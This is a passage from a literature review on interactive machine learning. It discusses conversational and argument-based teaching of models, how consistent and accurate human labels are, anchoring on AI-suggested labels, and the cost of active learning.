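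The two parties also have to establish that they are talking about the same thing, which conversation researchers call grounding. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that people use questions, replies and acknowledgements to establish that they have understood each other well enough to continue. An item on the screen gives the expert and the system something to point at, but they may have different information about it. If the expert has read G's covering letter and the software has received only two numbers, they are hardly discussing the same applicant. Query-by-Browsing handles this fairly well for database records. Pointing at a record shows which branch of the query included or excluded it, and pointing at a branch shows its records.

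Misunderstandings will still happen, so a conversation needs ways to repair them. Skeptical learning can correct a label, but if the expert misreads the question, neither side has a way to notice. *Towards Teachable Conversational Agents* (Chhibber and Law, 2021) describes a chatbot with some basic means of repair. People taught it to sort news articles into four topics by telling it which words mattered. When it did not recognise a reply, it could ask the person to rephrase or repeat it, or move on to the next article.

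Sixty online workers each taught a copy of the chatbot with 20 articles. In an average session, the person sent 200 messages and the chatbot sent 320. The chatbot's F1 score started at about 0.2. The best teachers raised it to around 0.7, the worst lowered it to 0.1, and the average was 0.48. Teachers who exchanged more messages and ran more tests got better results, though they may just have been more careful. A version that had already trained on 120,000 labelled articles gained almost nothing, scoring 0.890 without teachers, 0.901 with the best one and 0.884 with all of them combined. The study can't show whether chatting helped, because no comparison group typed the same words into an ordinary form.

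In a conversation, both parties should be able to take the initiative. In active learning, the system chooses which examples to ask about, and this can give the person a false picture of the model. *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning* (Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso, 2020) demonstrates this with artificial data in which 100 red points form 25 clusters among 941 blue points. Uncertainty sampling kept selecting points at the edges of the red clusters it had already found. Anyone judging the model by its predictions for those points would have seen it improve steadily, although it had missed the other clusters.

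Popordanoska and colleagues propose instead showing the person a summary of the whole model and letting them choose the next example from a region where it looks wrong. A simulated user did this successfully, but in the most favourable condition the simulation always identified the worst region correctly, and finding that region would be the hard part for a person. They also suggest alternating between the two kinds of turn, which would be closer to a conversation than either alone.

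The person can also ask questions. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) describes a system that explains a decision tree's predictions and answers follow-up questions beginning with "What if?". An expert could ask what would happen if F had five years' experience. This conversation doesn't train the model, because it changes only the explanation.

| System | Does a turn depend on the one before? | What both sides can refer to | What they can repair | Who leads |
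|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty sampling | Only through the model | One item | Nothing | System |
| CINCER | Yes | Two items | Either label | System |
| Query-by-Browsing | Yes | Records and the query | The query | Both |
| News chatbot | Yes | An article and its words | Unrecognised replies | Both |
| Choosing from a summary of the model | Yes | Regions of the data | The model's mistakes | Person |

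Training by labels and objections is an exchange of turns, but in most systems the expert cannot introduce a new subject, challenge the question or give a reason. Two older methods go further by having the expert explain differences between cases.

### Ripple-down rules

Ripple-down rules came out of years of maintaining GARVAN-ES1, an early medical expert system. According to *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules*, its maintainers noticed that experts justified their judgements but never described how they had reached them, and that the justifications changed with the context in which somebody asked for them. With ripple-down rules, the expert therefore justifies a correction to one case instead of stating general rules.

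Suppose the system's first rule is to invite anyone with at least 60 marks, which it acquired when the expert invited the applicant with 8 years and 70 marks. The steps for applicant F are as follows:

1. F has 90 marks, so the rule gives "invite", and the expert disagrees.
2. The system shows the stored applicant who gave rise to the rule.
3. The expert picks out a difference that justifies the correction, such as F having less than 3 years' experience.
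4. The system adds "less than 3 years: decline" as an exception beneath the first rule.

The exception affects only applicants who reach it through the first rule, so the expert doesn't have to consider what it might do elsewhere. If it later rejects somebody who deserves an invitation, the expert adds an exception to the exception. This also avoids the problem with putting the expert's reason at the top of a decision tree, because the reason applies only in the context where the expert gave it.

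Unlike most methods in this field, ripple-down rules have long been used by real experts. *Ripple Down Rules*, an annotated reading list from the University of New South Wales, mentions a pathology laboratory that built more than 16,000 rules for adding clinical comments to patients' biochemistry reports. *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011) examined the logs of a company that sells the method and found that experts kept adding rules for years. This is good evidence that experts can and will explain differences between cases as part of their work, but it doesn't show that the resulting systems are more accurate than ones trained on the same number of labels.

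In the basic method, the expert has to notice each mistake, so the system never takes the initiative. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* describes work on a version that would recognise when a case is beyond its competence and ask for help. A project described in the *Proceedings of the Pacific Knowledge Acquisition Workshop 2004* planned to have a conversational agent collect what an update needs: a case, its correct conclusion and the conditions that identify it.

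### Arguments and counterexamples about a bad bishop

Argument-based machine learning comes closest to the exchange that Dix and colleagues describe, and it existed well before their paper. In 2008, Možina, Guid and colleagues used it to teach a system the chess concept of a "bad bishop", roughly a bishop hemmed in by its own pawns (*Fighting Knowledge Acquisition Bottleneck with Argument Based Machine Learning*). Players agree on the idea but find it very hard to define.

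The researchers took 200 positions from real games. Experts had judged the bishop to be bad in 78 of them. Half of the positions were for training and half for testing. A chess program described each position with about 100 numerical features. The system learned four rules from the labels alone, and these were right for 72% of the test positions.

The system then picked the training position that its rules predicted worst and asked the experts why the bishop there was not bad. They answered that the pawns did not seriously restrict its movement. None of the existing features measured this, so the researchers programmed a new one. After retraining, the system found a counterexample, a bad bishop that could move just as freely, and asked why the two differed. The experts replied that the second position had more pawns on squares of the bishop's colour, some of them in the centre. With a feature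 for such pawns added, the system learned a rule that combined both reasons. The rule covered 39 of the 100 training positions, all correctly.

The procedure could not use one of the experts' answers. When asked why a certain bishop was not bad, they explained that it could join the queen in an attack on the king. Expressing this would have required several very sophisticated features, so the system moved on to another counterexample.

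After eight such discussions, which produced seven arguments and five new features, the rules classified 95% of the test positions correctly. Other learning algorithms also improved when given the new features, so some of the gain came from the features alone. But none did as well as the algorithm that also used the arguments.

This is a striking improvement from only eight discussions, but the study covers one concept, and the experts had already labelled all the training positions. The two experts, a woman grandmaster and a FIDE master, also co-wrote the paper, so they understood what the system needed better than most experts would. They had been unable to formalise the concept by hand.

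The exchange meets most of the requirements for a conversation. Each question depends on the previous answer, and the experts can introduce terms that the system lacked. But the system doesn't interpret those terms by itself. Možina assumes that an engineer mediates between the expert and the algorithm, because some steps, like turning an expert's remark into a new feature, would be difficult to automate.

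Asking for a reason can also expose wrong labels. In a later project on diagnosing tremors, the system asked a physician why one patient had the diagnosis on file. While trying to answer, the physician realised that somebody had overlooked strong symptoms, and after careful thought changed the diagnosis. In another case, the physician could not explain the label because a recorded measurement was wrong. Skeptical learning gets people to reconsider by telling them that the model predicts a different label. Here the physician found the mistake without being shown a different label, which ought to reduce the risk of people adopting the model's label uncritically, although two anecdotes can't establish that.

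Možina lists two weaknesses in the procedure. It starts from cases the model gets wrong, so it misses cases the model gets right for the wrong reason, which is the problem CAIPI was designed for. Experts also tend to give more reasons than necessary, which makes the rules too specific. Možina proposes showing the expert a similar case and asking whether a shorter argument would cover both, but had not yet used this step.

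### Questions in ordinary words

A language model can do much of the engineer's work, because it can phrase its own questions and use answers that don't correspond to any column in the files. If it asks the hiring expert what would justify inviting someone with two years' experience, the expert can reply "an outstanding covering letter", which the system couldn't have learned from a label, however well it chose the item.

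Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, tested such questions on 388 people and three subjects: which articles a person would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. GPT-4 asked the questions in one of three forms:

- It invented examples for the person to judge, like an article on fusion cuisine.
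- It asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person enjoys articles about health.
- It asked open questions, for instance about the person's hobbies and why they enjoy them.

Other participants wrote a paragraph describing their preferences. For the articles, two further groups labelled real examples, which the system chose either at random or to cover a wide range. Everyone had up to five minutes. GPT-4 then read what each person had written and predicted their answers to new cases. The researchers measured the probability GPT-4 gave to the person's actual answer and how quickly that probability rose.

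Questions gave better final predictions than paragraphs in six of ten settings, and did better in seven of ten when speed counted too. Yes-or-no questions did better than paragraphs in every setting, although for the moral question the difference could have been due to chance. For the articles, GPT-4's questions were significantly better than labelling real examples. People found answering the questions no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less so.

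One reason may be that people don't know their own criteria until they see a case. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" but later accepted one ending in ".edu". In the email task, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the written paragraphs than with no information about the person.

Unlike the rest of interactive machine learning, the method uses the conversation in place of training data and doesn't retrain a model. GPT-4 reads the whole transcript before each prediction, so it keeps the order of the turns and references to earlier answers, which the averaging model discards. The comparison with labelling is limited because five minutes is enough for only a few labels, and the system that chose examples selected them for variety rather than for how uncertain its predictions were. The study also used a 2023 model, and current ones probably ask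 better questions.

People don't always want a system to respond with a question. In *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026), 50 participants compared three responses to each of 230 messages: a direct answer, a question about the task, and a question that showed curiosity about the subject. They most often preferred the direct answer, although the curious questions more often made them want to keep thinking about the topic.

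People welcome questions more when the system can't answer without them. *Reasoning While Asking* (2026) trained a model to ask for missing information and tested it on school mathematics problems that lacked a necessary fact. Eight people made about 500 comparisons without knowing which model was which. In comparisons with an ordinary reasoning model, they preferred the new model 52% of the time and the ordinary one 20% of the time. The new model solved 59% of the problems, and the ordinary one solved 31%. Disputes over labels may fall between necessary and unnecessary questions, since the system could continue without asking but might then train on a mistake.

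A system that accepts free-text reasons must also turn them into something it can apply. Dix and colleagues suggest having a language model search the text for features the system already knows and for new terms it should learn. *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a similar approach. Participants described in their own words how a robot should move in pictured situations, for example how far it should keep from people, and two language models turned the descriptions into rules. The participants rated the rules and their explanations positively. But the researchers did not run the resulting preferences on a robot, so the ratings only show that the rules looked right to the participants.

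A system can also give reasons for its own questions. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), participants compared possible movements of a robot carrying coffee. Before some sets of questions, each participant read an explanation of what the robot had yet to learn, such as how far to stay from a laptop. They answered other sets without an explanation. An expert who knows why the system is asking about F can address the relevant quality of F instead of guessing which one matters.

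### Feeling understood and checking less

Clarifying questions can also make people less careful with the response that follows. Zheng and colleagues gave 180 people everyday decisions to make with an AI assistant, such as choosing a smart lock or an apartment, each with three fixed requirements. Half first answered two questions about their preferences, which the assistant's response then followed. Each person saw three responses, two of which broke one of the requirements.

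| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading a response | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct responses accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty responses accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty responses whose fault the person named | 38% | 30% |
| How well the assistant understood them (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |

The questions raised acceptance of correct responses by 15 percentage points and of faulty ones by 13, without making people noticeably better at telling the two apart. The difference in how often they named the fault could have been due to chance.

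Among people who had answered questions, 60% accepted a response whose fault concerned a topic the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when the fault concerned another topic. For example, the assistant might ask whether someone wanted to install the lock themselves, then recommend one they could install but that would arrive after the deadline. Zheng and colleagues suggest that once the assistant has asked about a topic and visibly used the answer, people treat that part of the task as settled. The experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of receiving a more personal response, because the two always occurred together.

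None of the participants was training a model, but the same thing could easily happen when an expert approves rules. Suppose the expert answers the system's question by saying that experience matters, and the system then proposes declining everyone with fewer than four years. The rule may look right because it uses the expert's reason, even though the expert has just invited G, who has three years. Showing G beside the rule would make the conflict visible and put less pressure on the expert to agree than having the assistant argue for the rule.

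## How accurate and consistent are the labels people give?

Suppose the hiring expert labels 100 applicants, labels them again a month later without seeing the first answers, and gives 20 of them a different label. Some of the changes may be slips, such as misreading a mark or clicking the wrong button. Others may occur because the expert now has a different view of what makes a good applicant. If a colleague did the second round instead, some of the differences could arise because the two people have different standards, even if both were careful.

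Different kinds of inconsistency need different responses. Asking again usually corrects a slip. When an expert has changed their mind, the new labels may be right by their current standard, and the old ones need revising. When two colleagues disagree, there may be no mistake to correct. Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017), in *Revolt*, point out that incomplete instructions lead paid online workers to interpret a category in different ways, so screening out workers with odd answers can mean rejecting honest work.

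### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of consistency is the share of applicants who get the same label both times, here 80%. But some of that agreement would occur by chance. If the expert invites 30 applicants in each round, two random selections of 30 would both invite an applicant 9% of the time ($0.3 \times 0.3$) and both decline one 49% of the time ($0.7 \times 0.7$), which makes 58% agreement. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with this chance agreement $p_e$:

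$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.58}{1 - 0.58} \approx 0.52.$$

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. In this example, the expert invites 20 applicants both times, declines 60 both times, changes 10 from invite to decline, and changes 10 from decline to invite. The expert reverses a third of the original invitations, even though the two sets of labels agree for 80% of applicants.

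The same 80% can mean very different things, depending on how common invitations are.

| Invited in each round | Chance agreement | Kappa | Invited both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 50% | 0.60 | 40 |
| 30 of 100 | 58% | 0.52 | 20 |
| 10 of 100 | 82% | −0.11 | 0 |

In the last row, the two rounds have no invited applicants in common. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to such measures, discusses how unequal label frequencies affect them and advises researchers to report confidence intervals and the pattern of disagreement.

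Some tasks allow several labels per item, so two answers can partly agree. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people identified techniques of social influence in texts, and labelled the same set of texts before and after the main task. The paper measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which can give credit for overlap. If someone marks "flattery" and "threat" the first time and "threat" and "bribe" the second, the answers share one label out of three. People learn from labelling, so a difference between the two rounds may be an improvement.

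None of these measures shows whether the labels are right. An expert who misreads a foreign qualification the same way twice is consistent. Only comparing the expert's labels with gold labels, which somebody has checked carefully, would reveal the error.

### Slips or a new definition?

The direction of the changes helps to separate slips from a change of mind. If the expert is equally careful in both rounds, slips should change about as many labels from "invite" to "decline" as from "decline" to "invite". If 18 applicants moved to "invite" and two to "decline", the expert has probably become more lenient. A standard test squares the difference between the two counts and divides by their sum, giving $(18-2)^2/(18+2) = 12.8$. Slips alone would produce a value above 3.84 only about 5% of the time. The test can't detect a change in the expert's definition that adds as many applicants as it removes.

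Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014), in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, call this kind of change "concept evolution": people refine their idea of a category while they are labelling. In one of their experiments, described in Amershi (2016), *Better Machine Learning Through Data*, nine machine-learning experts labelled the same 200 web pages twice, four weeks apart, and on average gave 81.7% of the pages the same label. For six of the nine, a test of symmetry like the one above found a significant change. The group was small, but slips alone would be unlikely to produce that result.

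Consistency also depends on what people have to judge. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), one Latin expert corrected a program's grammatical labels for medieval documents. When the same word sequence came up again weeks or months later, the expert chose the same part of speech 99.3% of the time and attached the word to the same place in the sentence every time. The paper treats these figures as an upper limit, because repeated phrases are the easiest to label consistently. The program may also have made the expert's answers more alike by repeating its suggestions.

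People answer less consistently when a question requires more interpretation. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, describes an expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled each segment with one of seven narrative functions. Months later, the expert put the boundaries in much the same places but labeled the segments differently in every myth. This is only an illustration, with one reader and three texts, but it shows that a person can be reliable on one part of a task but not another.

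### Grouping items before deciding

Ordinary labelling tools make people commit to a category before they have seen many examples. Structured labelling, proposed by Kulesza and colleagues, lets people sort items into groups within each category and name the groups. The hiring expert could put career changers in one group and people with foreign qualifications in another. After seeing 20 career changers, the expert might decide to invite them all and move the whole group at once. An assisted version also recommends a group for each new item and shows similar items.

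Amershi reports that people preferred structured labelling to the ordinary method, and that they labelled more consistently and revised their labels significantly more often with it. More revision is a good sign because it means people applied their latest definition to earlier items as well. Experiments with CueFlik, the image-search tool, also suggest that revision helps. Amershi and colleagues report that people who could undo their actions and return to earlier models trained better models in the same amount of time.

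Grouping also makes wrong decisions more consistent, so an expert who unfairly declines the whole group of career changers does the same kind of damage as a bad rule.

### Shifting criteria for judging language models

People who grade the output of language models also change their standards while grading. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), nine software developers used EvalGen, a tool that turns a person's criteria into automatic checks and compares the checks with the person's own grades. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after they saw new kinds of mistakes, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, in a task that involved extracting the names of people, companies and other entities from tweets, two developers began by rejecting any output that included a word other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require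 only that most of the words be proper nouns.

One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades. A high self-consistency score can therefore hide a change of mind. According to the paper, more time probably would not have settled the criteria, because people were adapting them to whatever the model produced.

It is harder to say whether such changes are improvements. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) asks how much people are refining their standards and how much they are just reacting to the particular outputs in front of them. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated a model's answers over three rounds tended to reward long answers with many references, whether or not the references were credible. Labels get worse when people's standards drift towards such surface features.

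Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas from 0 to 10 in two surveys, typically about three weeks apart. Most of the ideas came from a language model, but one written by people appeared in both surveys without the participants' knowledge. Its average rating rose by 0.44 points, which could have been chance. Individual ratings were much less stable. Agreement between the two surveys was 0.59 on a correlation-like measure where 1 is perfect, and a person's rating had to move by about 4.4 points before the change clearly exceeded ordinary variation.

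The researchers also used the first survey to train the system that chose the ideas for the second. The new ideas seemed better, but the gain disappeared after the researchers subtracted the change in ratings of the repeated idea. This correction is uncertain because that change may have been due to chance. Still, without the repeated idea, nobody could have told whether the system had improved or the rater had become more generous, and adding one already-rated item to each round of labelling takes little effort.

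### Items that are hard for both the model and the person

If people struggle with the same items as the model, uncertainty sampling collects its labels where they are least reliable.

*Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (2020) tested this with online workers, who judged from a person's census record whether that person earned more than $80,000 a year. They first practised on 20 records with the answers revealed. Each then answered 20 questions from a new model, which had started with two labelled records, and 20 from a trained model, which had already learned from 200 more correct labels. The order of the two models varied. Of the 36 workers in the analysis, 12 saw only the record, 12 also saw the model's prediction, and 12 saw the record with the prediction and an explanation.

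| Version | Labels correct, new model | Labels correct, trained model | Agreed with new model | Agreed with trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record only | 66.7% | 54.2% | 55.0% | 47.9% |
| With prediction | 62.1% | 58.8% | 58.3% | 55.8% |
| With prediction and explanation | 63.3% | 55.0% | 62.9% | 60.0% |

Workers answered the trained model's questions less accurately, a statistically significant difference. By that stage, the model could classify the easy records itself, so its questions covered only people whose income was hard to guess. The difficulty probably came from the records, since even one of the researchers, who knew the data well, matched the true answers only 75% of the time. A census record may lack the fact that decides someone's income, as applicant M's file lacked the covering letter.

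At 54% accuracy, a yes-or-no answer is barely better than a coin toss, and repeating the question doesn't help much. A majority vote would need about 15 answers to be right 90% of the time at 66.7% accuracy, but about 230 at 54.2%, assuming that each worker had the same chance of being right about every record and that their errors were independent. The 20 answers hardly changed the trained model's accuracy, but this doesn't show how much harm the wrong ones did, because the researchers had chosen a stage at which even correct labels would add little.

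People may be sure how to label an item that the model is uncertain about. In *Human Factors in Interactive Online Machine Learning*, Tegen, Davidsson and Persson (2023) had volunteers label photographs of cats and dogs. The model correctly classified about 64% of the photographs that active learning selected and 85% of those it left out, so the selected photographs were harder for the model. Given enough time, people had little trouble with either group. The model was uncertain because it had been trained on few examples, which more labels could fix. Uncertainty sampling is therefore most useful when the person has experience that the model lacks, and least useful when both lack the same information.

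Similar items can also be hard for people to compare. In a project called Assess MS, neurologists compared videos of patients with multiple sclerosis. The researchers found that the comparisons most informative for the software were poorly suited to people, who find it easier to distinguish very different videos. In *Teacher-Aware Active Robot Learning* (2019), Racca, Oulasvirta and Kyrki likewise argue that choosing questions only for the learner's benefit can slow the teacher down or cause more errors. They propose choosing questions that follow on from each other, so that the teacher needs less effort to answer.

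### Too little time to answer

The cat and dog experiment also tested what happens when people have to label too much at once. Its 18 volunteers saw one, three, six or nine photographs at a time and had four seconds for each set, which left less than half a second per photograph in sets of nine. Once the model had enough data, it marked its guesses in advance, and the volunteers could change them.

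With one or three photographs, people's labels were fairly accurate, and their models did about as well as those trained by a simulated user who never made mistakes. Label accuracy began to fall at six photographs and fell further at nine, where the simulated user trained clearly better models. An experiment with only the simulated user would therefore have overestimated how well people train models with nine photographs.

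When volunteers saw six or nine photographs at a time, active learning produced better models than showing them every photograph. On average, it showed them only 62% of the photographs, which gave them more time for each. But they always did the easier sets first, and at each level of difficulty they always used active learning second, so practice and tiredness may account for some of the differences.

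The design also treated no response as agreement. If a volunteer didn't have time to change the model's guess, the system recorded the guess as a label and trained the model on it. Since the model was wrong about roughly a third of the photographs that active learning selected, many of these labels would have trained it to repeat its mistakes. A system can avoid this by discarding items that nobody has confirmed.

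### When the system suggests a label

A suggested label can save effort, but people may accept it without forming their own opinion. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* with 410 online workers, who labelled passages from community conversations. In the main experiment, workers labelled passages about COVID-19 vaccines and local resources in New York, choosing from 20 themes such as mistrust or a wish to get back to normal. Five people labelled each of 200 passages without help, and other groups of five saw GPT-4's suggestions. The table shows how many of GPT-4's labels the workers also chose.

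| How many of the five had to choose the label | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least three | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover suggestions shown as text, as text that named AI as the source, and as pre-highlighted buttons. Highlighting the buttons produced the most unanimous answers.

Showing people the model's suggestions inflated its measured performance. GPT-4 scored an average F1 of 0.47 against the labels that people gave unaided, and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. Llama, another language model, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 on the same comparison. The suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude about the conversations. People found four passages that mentioned basing a vaccine decision on data when they worked without help, and 19 when they had GPT-4's text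 suggestions.

The experiment can't show whether GPT-4's suggestions made the labels worse, because the task is subjective and nobody knew the right answers. People working alone agreed with each other moderately at best, so GPT-4 may have identified some themes they missed. But agreement between annotators is no longer good evidence of quality once they have all seen the same suggestion.

Workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions took an average of 66 to 79 seconds per passage, compared with 54 seconds for those who worked without help, although part of the increase may have come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. They felt more confident and believed they understood the task better. They passed simple checks of their understanding about as often as the unaided group, so they were probably still reading the passages.

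Suggestions seem more useful when there is a right answer and a long list of labels to search. Desmond et al. (2021) had 54 online workers choose from 21 labels, with or without an interface that picked out the most probable ones, and report that the suggestions helped. Amershi and colleagues describe two studies in which people labelled emails and recordings of activities. People were most accurate when they saw enough context and the system's prediction, but not how uncertain the system was.

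### Explanations alongside the question

People need some knowledge of the subject to spot a bad suggestion from its explanation. *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* explained each prediction with a bar chart of the five facts that had most influenced it, such as occupation or marital status. Compared with seeing only the prediction, the chart helped workers who had done well in the practice round to label more accurately. It made workers who had done badly less accurate and more likely to accept wrong predictions. Only 12 people saw explanations, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The models learned about equally well in all three versions of the experiment.

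Explanations helped people judge the model. Those who saw them trusted the new model less than the other groups did, but their average trust rose from 2.42 for the new model to 2.99 for the trained one, on a five-point scale. This rise was appropriate, because after their 20 answers the new model was 64% accurate and the trained one 80%. Showing the prediction alone did not have this effect. Explanations could therefore help an expert decide when to stop labelling. However, they increased the workload for people with some experience of AI and lowered satisfaction among people who don't enjoy demanding thinking.

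The workers' comments suggest that a system should let people change how much a fact counts. Of 258 comments on the explanations, 81 asked for this kind of change, for instance that marital status should have less weight. Only 28 asked the system to remove a fact, add one or reverse its effect, and about 45% gave no usable feedback. CAIPI lets people mark a reason as irrelevant, so it could not have used the most common request.

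### A constant stream of questions

Frequent questions can make people feel less responsible for the teaching. In an experiment that Amershi and colleagues cite, 24 people taught a robot four simple concepts, such as a house made of two coloured shapes. The robot asked no questions in one session. In the other three, it asked after every example, only when it judged a question useful, or only when the person invited a question.

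Questions improved coverage. Without them, only six of the 24 people gave enough examples to identify the concept exactly, and people tended to overestimate what the robot had learned. The robot learned about equally well in all three sessions with questions, so asking constantly had no advantage over asking less often. Some people enjoyed not having to think about which example to show next, but others felt they were no longer in charge. When asked to choose between the two sessions with fewer questions, two-thirds preferred the one in which they decided when the robot could ask.

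Everyone did the session without questions first, and each session taught a different concept, which weakens the comparison between that session and the others. The experiment also measured how well the robot learned, not how often people gave wrong answers. It supports letting people control when they are asked questions, but it doesn't show that constant questioning makes individual labels less accurate.

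### Remedies

Asking for labels again works best for correcting slips, and it takes less work if the system repeats only some of the questions. In the first example, the two rounds agreed on 80 applicants, so the expert needs to label only the other 20 a third time. If the labels differ because two colleagues have different standards, a majority vote hides the disagreement, and it is better to keep both labels or clarify the instructions.

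An "unsure" option keeps guesses out of the training data. Suppose people are 95% accurate on 80 clear applicants and 60% accurate on 20 borderline ones. They make 12 mistakes if they have to label all 100, but four mistakes in 80 labels if they answer "unsure" for every borderline applicant. But the model then learns nothing about borderline cases, which active learning tends to choose. A system could instead treat "unsure" as evidence that the item is ambiguous, and stop asking about similar ones.

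People who are unsure at first may also become sure later. Tegen and colleagues mention a model of annotators who decline to label a particular kind of item until they have seen enough examples to know how. Its inventors tested it only in simulations, but it fits the way people refined their categories in the structured labelling study. Letting people give two possible labels is less drastic than letting them decline, and there is some evidence for it from real annotators. In a difficult image-labelling task, non-experts who could give two labels finished sooner than those who had to pick one, and their labels trained a more accurate classifier.

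Comparing items side by side helps when people can rank them more reliably than they can score them. In Assess MS, neurologists had struggled to score videos consistently. The researchers let them arrange small sets of videos in order and stack those that looked the same, and the software calculated scores from the order. This made the algorithm about 10% more accurate. But a ranking doesn't show where one category ends and the next begins. An expert who prefers candidate G to candidate F may want to invite both or neither, so the system still needs some items labelled by category.

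A system can also warn people only when their answers are probably wrong. *LabelAId* (2024) describes one that does this for volunteers who map problems with pavements. In a user study, it raised the share of participants' labels that were correct by up to 19% without slowing people down. Those who received the warnings felt they had learned more, but their measured learning was similar to that of people who did not receive them.

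If the system hides its suggestion until the person has answered, the suggestion can't shape the first answer. Schroeder and colleagues did not test this order, and suggestions would still influence some final answers, since people often change an answer when a machine contradicts them. The main advantage is that the system can store the first and final answers separately. The first answers then show how well people agree with each other and with the model, even if training uses the final labels. When time is short, the expert could answer unaided for only a random sample of applicants and see suggestions for the rest.

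## What do the labels cost, and is there a cheaper way to get them?

Repeating questions and checking a random sample both improve the labels, but somebody has to pay for the extra time. Most experiments on active learning count labels instead of time. That works as a measure of cost only if every label takes about equally long and nothing else costs much. A fuller measure is

$$C = S + w\,(n\,t + d + v).$$

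$S$ is the cost of setting up the software, $w$ the annotator's wage, $n$ the number of answers and $t$ the average time per answer. $d$ is the paid time the annotator spends waiting for the model to retrain, and $v$ is the time people spend checking the result.

Suppose the hiring model reaches the same accuracy with 500 applicants chosen by uncertainty sampling as with 700 chosen at random. The applicants chosen by uncertainty sampling are borderline, so the expert needs 12 seconds to label each one, compared with 8 seconds for a random one. The 500 labels then take 6,000 seconds, and the 700 labels take 5,600. Uncertainty sampling would save time only if each borderline applicant took less than $700/500 = 1.4$ times as long as a random one, or 11.2 seconds.

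The other terms make selection look worse here. If the expert labels in ten batches and waits a minute after each, the waiting adds 600 seconds. The expert also needs a separate random sample to measure the model's accuracy, and 100 applicants at 8 seconds each add another 800. With random labels, the system can estimate accuracy by repeatedly training on some of them and testing on the rest. At $18 an hour, the totals are $37 with selection and $28 without. A day of an engineer's time to connect the model to the labelling tool would cost more than either.

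Choosing which examples to label is more likely to save money when each label is expensive. If a doctor who earns $200 an hour needs five minutes per scan, borderline or not, 700 labels cost about $11,700 and 500 cost about $8,300. The difference would pay for several days of engineering.

### Studies that timed annotators

In 2008, Settles and two colleagues studied real annotation times in four tasks. Settles reports in his survey that the times varied considerably between items in some of the tasks, and that selection methods which ignore annotation time may do no better than random choice.

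Choosing which examples to label can still save time as well as labels. Haertel, Ringger and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the Costs of Sampling Methods in Active Learning for Annotation*, modelled how many hours grammatical labelling takes. By their estimate, reaching 96.5% accuracy on a standard collection of English text took 77% fewer hours with active learning than with random selection.

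The saving also depends on who answers. Baldridge and Palmer (2009), in *How well does active learning actually work?*, timed an expert and a non-expert as they annotated texts to document a language. The expert did best with uncertainty sampling and gained little from a classifier's suggestions. The non-expert did best with random selection and suggestions. With only one person of each kind, Baldridge and Palmer could not separate expertise from personal habits. The result is still plausible, because a non-expert may not know enough to label difficult items.

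A system could therefore choose whom to ask as well as what to ask. *Proactive learning* (Donmez and Carbonell, 2008) extended active learning to several imperfect annotators with different costs. For example, an expert might charge $1 per label and be right 95% of the time, while online workers charge 5 cents. If workers are right 70% of the time and make independent errors, a majority vote needs 15 of them to match the expert's accuracy, at a cost of 75 cents. On harder items, where workers are right only 60% of the time, it needs about 65 of them and costs $3.25, which is more than the expert charges.

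### What practitioners report

Published experiments mostly simulate the annotator, so they provide little evidence about set-up and waiting. In *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*, Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025) asked people who work on language processing about their own projects, and received 144 complete responses between December 2024 and January 2025. In a similar survey in 2009, 20% of respondents had used active learning to support annotation. This time, 63 of the 120 respondents who had used any computational method to overcome a shortage of labels had tried it. That share is probably higher than in the field as a whole, because the researchers had emailed 601 people who had published papers on active learning.

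The survey covers 33 projects since 2020 in which active learning chose items for human annotators. Respondents considered 91% of the projects successful, but thought active learning was effective in only 67%. Even so, 28 of the 33 would use it again. Those who had found it less effective most often blamed a lack of suitable tools (24%), the effort of setting it up (21%) and poor performance (21%). Only 9% said that it had failed to reduce the cost of annotation, but few of them could have known, because measuring how many labels it saved would also require labeling a random set and training a second model, which could use up the saving.

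More than half of the respondents would accept waiting a day for the model to retrain. Retraining took under a minute in some projects and up to a week in others. Crayons, by contrast, had to respond within three seconds because its user was watching the screen. Annotators who label a batch and then do other work cost nothing while the model retrains, so $d$ can be close to zero even when retraining is slow.

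Romberg and colleagues also describe a lasting obstacle, which is that the saving from active learning is hard to predict. They cite Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2019), who found that the benefits of active learning did not carry over reliably from one model or task to another. A team has to choose a model and a selection method before it has the labels that would show which combination works. The labels also suit the model used to select them. If an employer collects labels near the averaging model's boundary and later switches to a neural network, those labels may be less useful to the new model than a random set.

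### Human and machine labels for TikTok comments

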